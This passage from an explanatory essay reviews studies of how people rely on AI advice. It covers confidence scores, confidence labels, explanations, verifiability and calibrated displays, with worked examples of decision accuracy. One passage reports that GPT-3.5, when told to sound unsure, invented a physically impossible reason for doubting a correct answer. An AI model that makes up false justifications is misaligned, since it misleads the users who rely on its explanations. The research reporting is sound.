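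Over 1,440 such decisions, the teams were right 43% of the time before seeing the AIs' answers and 82% of the time afterwards. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59% of the time. When a team started with the right answer, it switched to an AI's wrong answer only 1.7% of the time.

That figure covers only teams that were initially right. About half the time, the players had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had, and in 96% of those cases they took an AI's answer. About 27% of the answers they accepted were wrong. If we count every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, these teams overrelied on AI in roughly one decision in eight. Many of these decisions were reasonable because the players usually had no better answer, but they show that experts also defer heavily to AI when they don't know.

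Confidence scores seemed to matter little. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted what the players mentioned when they revised an answer. Players followed agreement between the AIs in 55% of revisions and their own knowledge in 35%. They relied on the confidence scores in 2%, and were right in 52% of those cases.

The players had good reason to ignore the scores. The tournaments used 16 AI systems that different people had built in different ways, so 90% from one system might mean much less than 90% from another. When an AI disagreed with the players, its score was close to useless for deciding who was right.

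One question asked for the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players said nitrogen. One AI said carbon with 93% confidence, and the other said nitrogen with 87%. Following the more confident AI would have led to the wrong answer, but the players could check by counting, since boron is element 5, nitrogen is 7 and fluorine is 9. On another question, one AI agreed with the players at 95% confidence, while a second gave a different answer at 80%. The second had cited the wording of the question, so the players switched to its answer, which was right.

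These cases fit the idea that arguments can override confidence when people can check them. Quiz questions also contain several clues, so experienced players can often recognise a right answer they couldn't think of themselves. The players also had practice, and as the tournament went on, they went from picking the correct AI in 27% of disagreements between the AIs to picking it in 75%.

On another kind of question, an AI could answer for the team unless the team muted it. When one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence and the correct answer was Christ, the players immediately asked to mute it. But teams usually muted an AI later than would have been best.

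This is useful evidence that people don't always follow confident AI advice, but weaker evidence that confidence has no influence. The confidence scores weren't assigned at random, and a sure-sounding explanation could have persuaded players even if they never mentioned the score beside it. The players were also experts who worked in teams, saw two AIs at once and scored points as they played, whereas a typical user works alone, sees one answer and may never learn whether it was right.

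Agreement misled the teams more than confidence scores did. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team missed the right answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams that had been right switched to it more than 10% of the time, compared with their usual 1.7%. AI systems trained on similar text may make the same mistake, so checking one chatbot against another can leave a user more confident but no better informed.

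### People's own confidence changes too

Wrong advice can do harm even after people stop looking at it, because people who work with an AI may adopt some of the AI's confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people used details such as age, occupation and education to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 alone again.

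During the middle stage, participants gave their own prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's on each question. The AI was right 80% of the time and stated 80% confidence on average, so it was well calibrated overall. The researchers measured how far each person's average confidence was from the AI's. This gap shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations when people worked with the AI. When they worked alone again, it was still about 0.3 standard deviations smaller than at the start.

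People's confidence moved towards the AI's, which reflected the AI's accuracy rather than their own. Without its help, they were right only 64% of the time, and their accuracy didn't change significantly over the three stages. If someone with that accuracy started out 65% confident and drifted up to 75%, they would go from nearly calibrated to 11 points overconfident. Someone who started at 90% and drifted down would become better calibrated.

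Telling people after each question whether they were right reduced this effect. Without that feedback, the gap shrank by 0.53 standard deviations while people used the AI and was still 0.41 smaller afterwards. With feedback, it shrank by 0.32 while they used the AI and was 0.18 smaller afterwards, though the 0.18 could be due to chance. The AI's role made no significant difference, whether it advised people, shared the decision with them or made the decision while they watched.

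Everyone in the experiment saw the same AI confidence, so it can't show that a less confident AI would have made people less confident. A comparison group that never saw the AI would also have helped, because people's confidence may change as they get used to a task. But the result resembles the confidence matching that researchers have found between human partners, and familiarity with the task alone doesn't easily explain the effect of feedback.

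The same thing can happen on tasks without a single right answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and an office recruitment day. In one study, 200 people could choose whether to see a plan written by ChatGPT. Those who asked for it tended beforehand to be less confident in themselves and more confident in AI. In a second study, the researchers decided at random which of 300 people saw the AI's plan. Seeing it made people more confident in the AI and in their own planning.

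The researchers had deliberately removed an important step from each AI plan. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended not to notice the missing step. An omission like this is especially hard to catch because a user can check every sentence in the plan and find nothing wrong. Tone of voice and confidence scores don't help either, since they apply only to the steps the plan includes.

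Confidence that a person gets from an AI could also mislead a group. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about next year's inflation and then goes to a meeting feeling 76% sure. Her colleagues don't know that her confidence came from a chatbot, and may take it as a sign that she has studied the question. None of these experiments followed people into a group discussion, so this is only a prediction. If it is right, the confidence heuristic could spread an AI's mistake even among people who would never defer to a chatbot themselves.

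### Is it the answer, the fluency or the confidence?

Advice could influence people because it gives them an answer when they have none, because it is fluent (smoothly and fully written), or because it is stated confidently. Designers need to know which matters most, since adding "I'm only 40% sure" will help little if most of the harm comes from giving an answer at all.

| Task | Was advice sometimes absent? | How confident was the advice? | Could users check it on the spot? |
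|---|---|---|---|
| Film details | Yes, at random | Always asserted plainly | Hardly ever |
| Reasoning puzzles | Yes, at random | Wrong answers always confident | Yes |
| Quiz questions | No, but teams answered first | Varied between AIs, not at random | Sometimes |
| Income predictions | Yes, before and after the AI stage | Same set of scores for everyone | No |
| Event plans | Yes, at random in the second study | Same text for everyone | Partly |

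The evidence is strongest for the combined effect of being given an answer that is both fluent and confident. People given one were much less willing to say "I don't know" and usually felt surer. These experiments can't separate the effect of fluency from that of confidence, because they never tested advice that was fluent but tentative, or confident but clumsy.

These experiments also didn't isolate fluency. The film answers used details that could easily pass for knowledge, such as the exact model year of a car. One named the wrong actress, which anyone who remembered the film might have noticed. A bare "Fiat 500" might have persuaded fewer people, but the experiments didn't test that. Colombatto and colleagues showed the AI's plans to some people as bullet points and to others as continuous prose, but they didn't report how the two compared in the first study.

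Earlier experiments give a better idea of what stated confidence adds. Li and Steyvers's participants started out giving the overconfident AI's 50% claims a 65% chance of being right. By the same estimates, they would have given its 90% claims about an 85% chance, so stated confidence made a clear difference from the start. But they also trusted the 50% claims more than the AI's stated confidence warranted, which suggests that people give an answer some weight just because an AI proposed it.

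We also can't test the prediction about checking by comparing these experiments. Unpaid participants asked for advice on about 90% of the film questions but opened the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles. We would expect this if people rely on AI more when they can't work out an answer themselves. But the film questions were also more obscure, the participants came from different places, and people may enjoy solving the kind of puzzles used.

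None of these five studies varied stated confidence and demonstrability together. A study that did would give people the same kinds of wrong answer, sometimes stated with certainty and sometimes with doubt, on questions they can check and on questions they can't. If the confidence heuristic works with AI as it seems to in groups, doubtful wording should prevent more mistakes on the questions people can't check, because people who check a wrong answer will reject it however sure it sounds. But Shaw and Nave's participants mostly didn't check, so doubtful wording might also help on demonstrable questions by prompting people to do the arithmetic. The next section describes a study bearing on that possibility, which put confidence labels on AI advice about logic puzzles.

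## Can a calibrated confidence display stand in for a demonstration?

A calibrated confidence display can partly stand in for a demonstration. The display is a number, label or phrase that shows the user how likely an AI's answer is to be correct. It helps people decide when to follow the AI if the AI is clearly less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. But it can't show which of the AI's confident answers are wrong, and nobody can test it on questions whose answers never become known.

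### Confidence labels on logic puzzles

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. People first answered alone. They then saw a simulated AI system's answer, with a note that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and were allowed to change their own answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. Its advice was still useful, since people in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles.

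On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence label matched whether its answer was right, so it was either highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong. On seven, the label was mismatched, with the AI either highly confident and wrong or slightly confident and right. On the other five, the AI was moderately confident. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label matched, but by only 2 points when it was mismatched.

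The researchers also compared how often people responded badly to the advice with how often they responded well. In the table, 1 means the two were equally common, and higher numbers are worse.

| | Highly confident | Moderately confident | Slightly confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Stayed wrong despite right advice | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |

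When the AI gave the right answer with low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer mostly stayed wrong. People who had started with a right answer sometimes gave it up after confident wrong advice, but more often they kept it. This fits the evidence from the quiz tournaments that people who answer first are harder to mislead.

People tended to ignore answers the AI labeled low-confidence, whether they were right or wrong. Doubtful wording could help on puzzles like these by prompting people to check the AI's answer, but if the labels had led people to check successfully, they would have accepted the right answers and rejected the wrong ones. Some people may have tried to check and failed, because the puzzles were hard.

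Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but calibration usually describes a whole set of answers rather than a single one. Under their definition, every wrong answer that a perfectly calibrated AI gave at 80% confidence would count as miscalibrated. Every label would match only if the AI's confidence perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

Everyone in the study saw the same AI, so the study didn't compare a calibrated AI with a miscalibrated one. Only eight of the AI's 15 high or low labels matched the answer, so the labels as a whole were almost useless. People did well when they followed a label that matched and badly when they followed one that didn't. This is good evidence that people act on confidence labels, but we can't infer from it how much a realistic calibrated display would help.

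Some of the difference between 20 and 2 points may also come from the puzzles. Everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so the advice may have been easier to use on the eight puzzles that happened to have matching labels. No group saw the AI's answers without labels.

Someone who had solved one of these puzzles could, in principle, have demonstrated the answer, but the participants saw only an answer and a label, so they had to judge the source. We can't assume that labels would have the same effect on how people judge an inflation forecast, which nobody can demonstrate to be correct.

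### Wording that fits the model's confidence

Some AI systems have a useful signal of their own accuracy that users don't see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this signal reaches readers. Participants read a question, a language model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They couldn't see the probability the model had internally assigned to the answer.

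| Model and questions | Discrimination, model's internal probability | Discrimination, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 78% | 59% |

The readers did only slightly better than chance, which is again 50%. They also tended to overrate the answers, especially on the multiple-choice questions, where the models were right only about half the time.

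In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations in nine styles, ranging from a bare "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" to long explanations that began with "I am sure". Readers trusted the answers least when the explanation used "not sure", more with "somewhat sure" and most with "sure", so they understood the wording.

Longer explanations also made participants trust answers more, much as a confident tone does, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination averaged 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and a phrase about how sure it was, a difference that could be due to chance.

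A written explanation demonstrates an answer only if the reader can follow it. Many of these questions needed specialist knowledge that most of the readers lacked. On the multiple-choice questions, where readers also gave their own answer, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions.

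Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only readers' estimates from cases where the two matched, such as when a reader had seen "I am not sure" and the model's internal probability was low. Compared with estimates based on the models' ordinary wording, these were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

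The researchers only simulated this system, by selecting data, and the models are now old. The hedged explanations also contained invented doubts. One question was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that they might be moving in different directions, which carts that are stuck together cannot do. A plain phrase or number would have conveyed the uncertainty without giving readers a bad reason for it.

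Better estimates also don't guarantee better decisions. A reader who correctly concludes that an answer has only a 40% chance of being right may as well keep it if she has no better one.

### A probability or an explanation?

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared probabilities with explanations directly. In one experiment, 80 students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the US law school entrance exam with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI got six right. Each student saw the AI's answer either alone or with one kind of support.

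| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students who read the AI's explanations did better than the AI's 60%. They followed more of its right answers and also caught more of its mistakes. The explanations apparently gave them something to check, as a colleague's argument does. They still left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

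The AI's probabilities didn't help the students, but the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so a student who paid close attention to the probabilities could still have gone wrong. The experiment is a fair test of that display, but not of one whose probabilities distinguish well between right and wrong answers. It also had only 20 students in each group.

Results differed on visual puzzles, where people worked out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. In a study of 100 students, those without AI got 24.6% right and those with it got between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on the support they saw. No kind of support was clearly better than the AI's answer alone. Students who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2% for those who read its explanations, but this difference could be due to chance.

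A smaller study of 27 students showed that an explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Their accuracy on the visual puzzles rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

The students also seem to have underused the probabilities. For the group that had seen them, the researchers tested a simple rule that used the AI's answer when one option's probability was well above the others, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The rule got 69.5% right, compared with the students' 60.5%. The researchers devised it afterwards and didn't test it on new people, so it may look better than it is.

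Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations worked better on the exam questions because those questions were also verbal, whereas readers had to translate a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. They may be right, but the two tasks also involved different AI models, whose probabilities behaved differently.

### Explanations that let people check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. They compare this verifiability with demonstrability in group research.

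In one of their examples, an AI claims that there is a way through a maze, and the user can either trust it or solve the maze. But if the AI highlights a path, the user can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. The highlighted path is much less useful when it is blocked, because there could still be another way through.

Most explanations in AI research don't let the user check whether an answer is correct. A system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might show that age and earlier arrests influenced its prediction the most. That describes how the system reached its answer, but the user still can't tell whether this defendant will reoffend.

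Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either could alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, they did, but it was unclear whether the explanations were the reason, since displaying the AI's answers and confidence also had this effect. This pattern supports the theory, although Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves and could see the results. The three unclear cases indicate that confidence displays can help people outperform the AI on some tasks.

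The quiz tournaments described earlier provide some independent support. The players made little use of confidence scores, but Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The players could check these explanations against the clues in front of them.

When people can look at the evidence, many seem to prefer it to an AI's confidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on factual claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. People saw the verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage and some text, and could open two documents the AI had based its verdict on. For every claim, 64% of people opened both documents, and only three people never opened any. People reported finding the evidence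 useful more often than they did anything else on the screen.

The researchers had even redesigned the task to make people pay more attention to the AI. In early trials, people had unlimited time to say whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. In the final version, they had five minutes and chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. The researchers also told them to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Outside the laboratory, people would have to judge how reliable the sources were, and might be less willing to read them.

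### Earlier attempts to make people more careful

In a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people trusted an AI's predictions more when its confidence was above 80% and less when it was below 60%, Fregosi and colleagues report. But their decisions didn't improve. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that people also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence, so they knew when to doubt it but had nothing better to use instead.

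Two years later, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that people sometimes did better when an AI appeared more confident than it was, because people have trouble interpreting probabilities. If users react too weakly to a calibrated 80%, an exaggerated number may bring them closer to the right decision. So a calibrated display doesn't always produce the best decisions. But exaggeration is risky, since Fregosi and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers when the AI sounded sure. It would also mislead any user who had learned to take the numbers at face value.

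*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three other ways to reduce overreliance on GPT-4o. The 400 participants answered law school exam questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar, first alone and then with advice. Some saw a disclaimer telling them to verify the advice, some saw the words the model was least certain about highlighted, and some got guidance that didn't state the answer outright.

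These measures reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, including good advice. Only the disclaimer helped people tell when to follow the advice, and only on the exam questions. In some cases, people became more confident after following bad advice or rejecting good advice than after deciding correctly. Withholding the direct answer helped people stick to their own right answers, but they took much longer.

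Like Ann's constant 60% in the earlier example, a general warning doesn't help people choose which answers to doubt.

### Two displays, both calibrated

Suppose a user answers 100 questions with an AI's help, and each question has many possible answers. The AI is right on 70 of them. The user alone would be right on half of any set of these questions, including those the AI gets wrong. The user knows this and follows the AI whenever its displayed confidence is above 50%.

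If the display shows 70% for every answer, the user always follows the AI and gets 70 right. Suppose the display instead shows 95% for 60 answers and 32.5% for the other 40. The AI is right on 57 of the 60 and 13 of the 40, so it is still right on 70. The user follows it on the 60 and gets 57 right, then ignores it on the 40 and gets 20 right, for a total of 77.

Both displays are perfectly calibrated. The second is more useful only because it discriminates better.

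Now suppose the answers are demonstrable, so that the user recognises the right answer whenever either the user or the AI has it. This is the truth-wins pattern in a group of two. The user is wrong on half of the AI's 30 mistakes, so both are wrong on only 15 questions and the user gets 85 right.

| What the user has | Questions correct |
|---|---|
| A display of 70% on every answer | 70 |
| A display of 80% on 60 answers and 55% on 40 | 70 |
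| A display of 95% on 60 answers and 32.5% on 40 | 77 |
| A display of 100% on 70 answers and 0% on 30 | 85 |
| Demonstrable answers, with any display | 85 |

The display in the second row is also calibrated, and it does discriminate between right and wrong answers. But it doesn't help this user, because confidence scores improve a decision only if they sometimes change it, and 55% is still better than the user's own 50%.

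The display in the fourth row does as well as a demonstration, but only because it identifies all of the AI's mistakes. Existing AI systems are far from doing this. In the third row, a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one about 86% of the time, counting ties as half. Even that is slightly better than the 84% for the best model in the satellite-image test described earlier.

Most of the eight questions that separate 77 from 85 are among the 40 that the AI answers with low confidence. The AI gets 13 of those right, but the user ignores its low-confidence answers and misses about half of the 13. The other one or two are among the three questions that the AI gets wrong at 95% confidence, some of which the user would have got right alone.

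The example favours the display because it assumes the user is equally good at every question. Suppose the user is still right on 50 questions overall, but on only 12 of the 40 where the AI is unsure. The user then does slightly better by following the AI on those 40 as well, even though it is right on only 32.5% of them, and the total falls back to 70. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem. A user who could recognise right answers would still get about 80, because the user and the AI would still make some different mistakes.

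### A test with coloured dots

Li and Steyvers (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2025) tested the effect of discrimination in an experiment with 110 people. Participants watched moving dots for three seconds and judged which of four colours was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could change their own answer. The dots were gone by then, so nobody could demonstrate which answer was right. Participants learned the correct answer after each of the 100 trials.

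The final column of the table shows what an ideal user would achieve, according to the researchers' formula. This user knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence and follows it only when it is more likely to be right than they are. The formula adds up the two kinds of decision:

accuracy = (share of own answers kept × accuracy on those) + (share of AI answers followed × AI's accuracy on those)

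In the example with 100 questions, this gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.77. The figures in the final column come from applying the same reasoning to each group's accuracy before advice, assuming that people are equally sure of all their own answers.

| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% | 66% |
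| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% | 78% |

With an AI that was right 66% of the time, people's final accuracy rose from 67% to 78% as the AI's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people as much as the best of the more accurate ones, because people could tell when to ignore it. A buyer who compares AI systems only on accuracy could therefore choose the less helpful one.

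This is the best evidence that a confidence display can replace some of what a demonstration does. People were more accurate than they or the AI had been alone, on a question that nobody could settle by argument. But they found out the right answer every time, so they had many chances to learn what the AI's confidence meant. The largest gains also required 99% discrimination, far above the scores of current language models.

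### What a confidence display leaves out

In the example with 100 questions, three of the 60 answers at 95% confidence are wrong. The display doesn't distinguish these three from the other 57, so the user can either accept all 60 or check all 60. A finer display might divide them into answers at 99% and answers at 85%, but the top group would still contain mistakes unless it reached 100%.

A demonstration shows whether a particular answer is correct. When an AI in the quiz tournament wrongly answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, the players could reject the answer by counting along the periodic table, without knowing how well calibrated the AI was. The mistake doesn't show that the AI was badly calibrated, since a calibrated system should be wrong on about seven in every hundred answers given with 93% confidence.

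This matters most when a mistake can do serious harm. A reader who wants to know the colour of a turtle in a film can accept a wrong answer one time in 20, but a hospital that uses an AI's advice on doses can't. Even if the advice is right 95% of the time across many patients, as displayed, a doctor can't tell from that figure whether a particular dose is wrong.

A confidence display also doesn't teach anyone how to find the answer. Some students learned a method from discussing the Linda puzzle. If an AI had instead shown them the right answer with 95% confidence, they wouldn't have learned a method for solving the next puzzle or become better at noticing the AI's mistakes on similar ones.

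An answer backed only by a confidence display is harder to pass on in a group than one backed by a demonstration. Someone who understands why the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs five cents can convince a colleague who has never heard of the AI and doesn't trust her, but someone who knows only that the AI was 95% confident has to convince the colleague that the AI's confidence is reliable. If another member brings a different answer from a different AI at 90%, the group can't decide between the answers by comparing the two numbers unless it knows how well each system's confidence has matched its accuracy.

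Finally, someone has to test the display by scoring many of its answers, which is slow for inflation forecasts and may never be possible for questions like the jury's. A confidence of 85% looks just as precise whether or not anyone has tested the display on similar questions.

### When a track record beats an argument

A defender of confidence displays could reply that this sets the standard too high. Nobody can demonstrate the answer to a judgmental task, so the group has to judge the source, and a tested display is a much better basis for that than tone of voice. If a system has made several hundred inflation forecasts, and about 80% of those it made at 80% confidence came true, that record is evidence about its next forecast, though it can't prove the forecast any more than a colleague's plausible story about energy prices can.

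The evidence supports this reply for questions that people can score later. In Li and Steyvers's later experiment, when participants could see whether a simulated AI had been right, most learned to correct even for an overconfident display. People also seem to give a track record some weight unprompted. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, Rechkemmer and Yin showed in 2022 that an AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers, but the accuracy they had observed more strongly affected whether they accepted them. However, the equality bias found in pairs of people suggests that users may still give a good record less weight than it deserves.

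The defender can also point out that arguments mislead people who can't follow them. In the example with 100 questions, the user and the AI are both right on 35 and both wrong on 15. On the other 50, only one of them is right. If the user hears the case for each answer and picks the right one a share *q* of the time, then:

questions correct = 35 + 50*q*

The user has to choose correctly in 84% of these cases to match the 77 from the better display, and in 70% to match the 70 from following the AI. People who couldn't solve the route puzzle described earlier judged solutions well enough to meet both standards, but those who couldn't solve the strategy game did worse than chance. Someone who judged arguments that badly would do much better by following a tested confidence number.

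The danger is greater with an AI that can write a fluent explanation for any answer. Fok and Weld describe several studies in which simply seeing an explanation made people trust an AI more, in some cases regardless of the explanation's quality. Longer explanations had the same effect in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. An explanation that users can't check makes the AI more persuasive without protecting them, so a plain number may be safer for them.

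Users can sometimes combine the two. Suppose the user in the example can recognise right answers but has time to check only 40 of the 100. If the user accepts the 60 answers at 95% and checks the 40 at 32.5%, the user will get about 83 or 84 right. That is only one or two fewer than the user would get by checking all 100, for less than half the work. With the display that shows 70% for every answer, the user would have to pick 40 at random and would get only about 76. But combining the two works only if the user can check the uncertain answers. A user who sees a low number next to an inflation forecast knows to be careful but has no way to find a better forecast.
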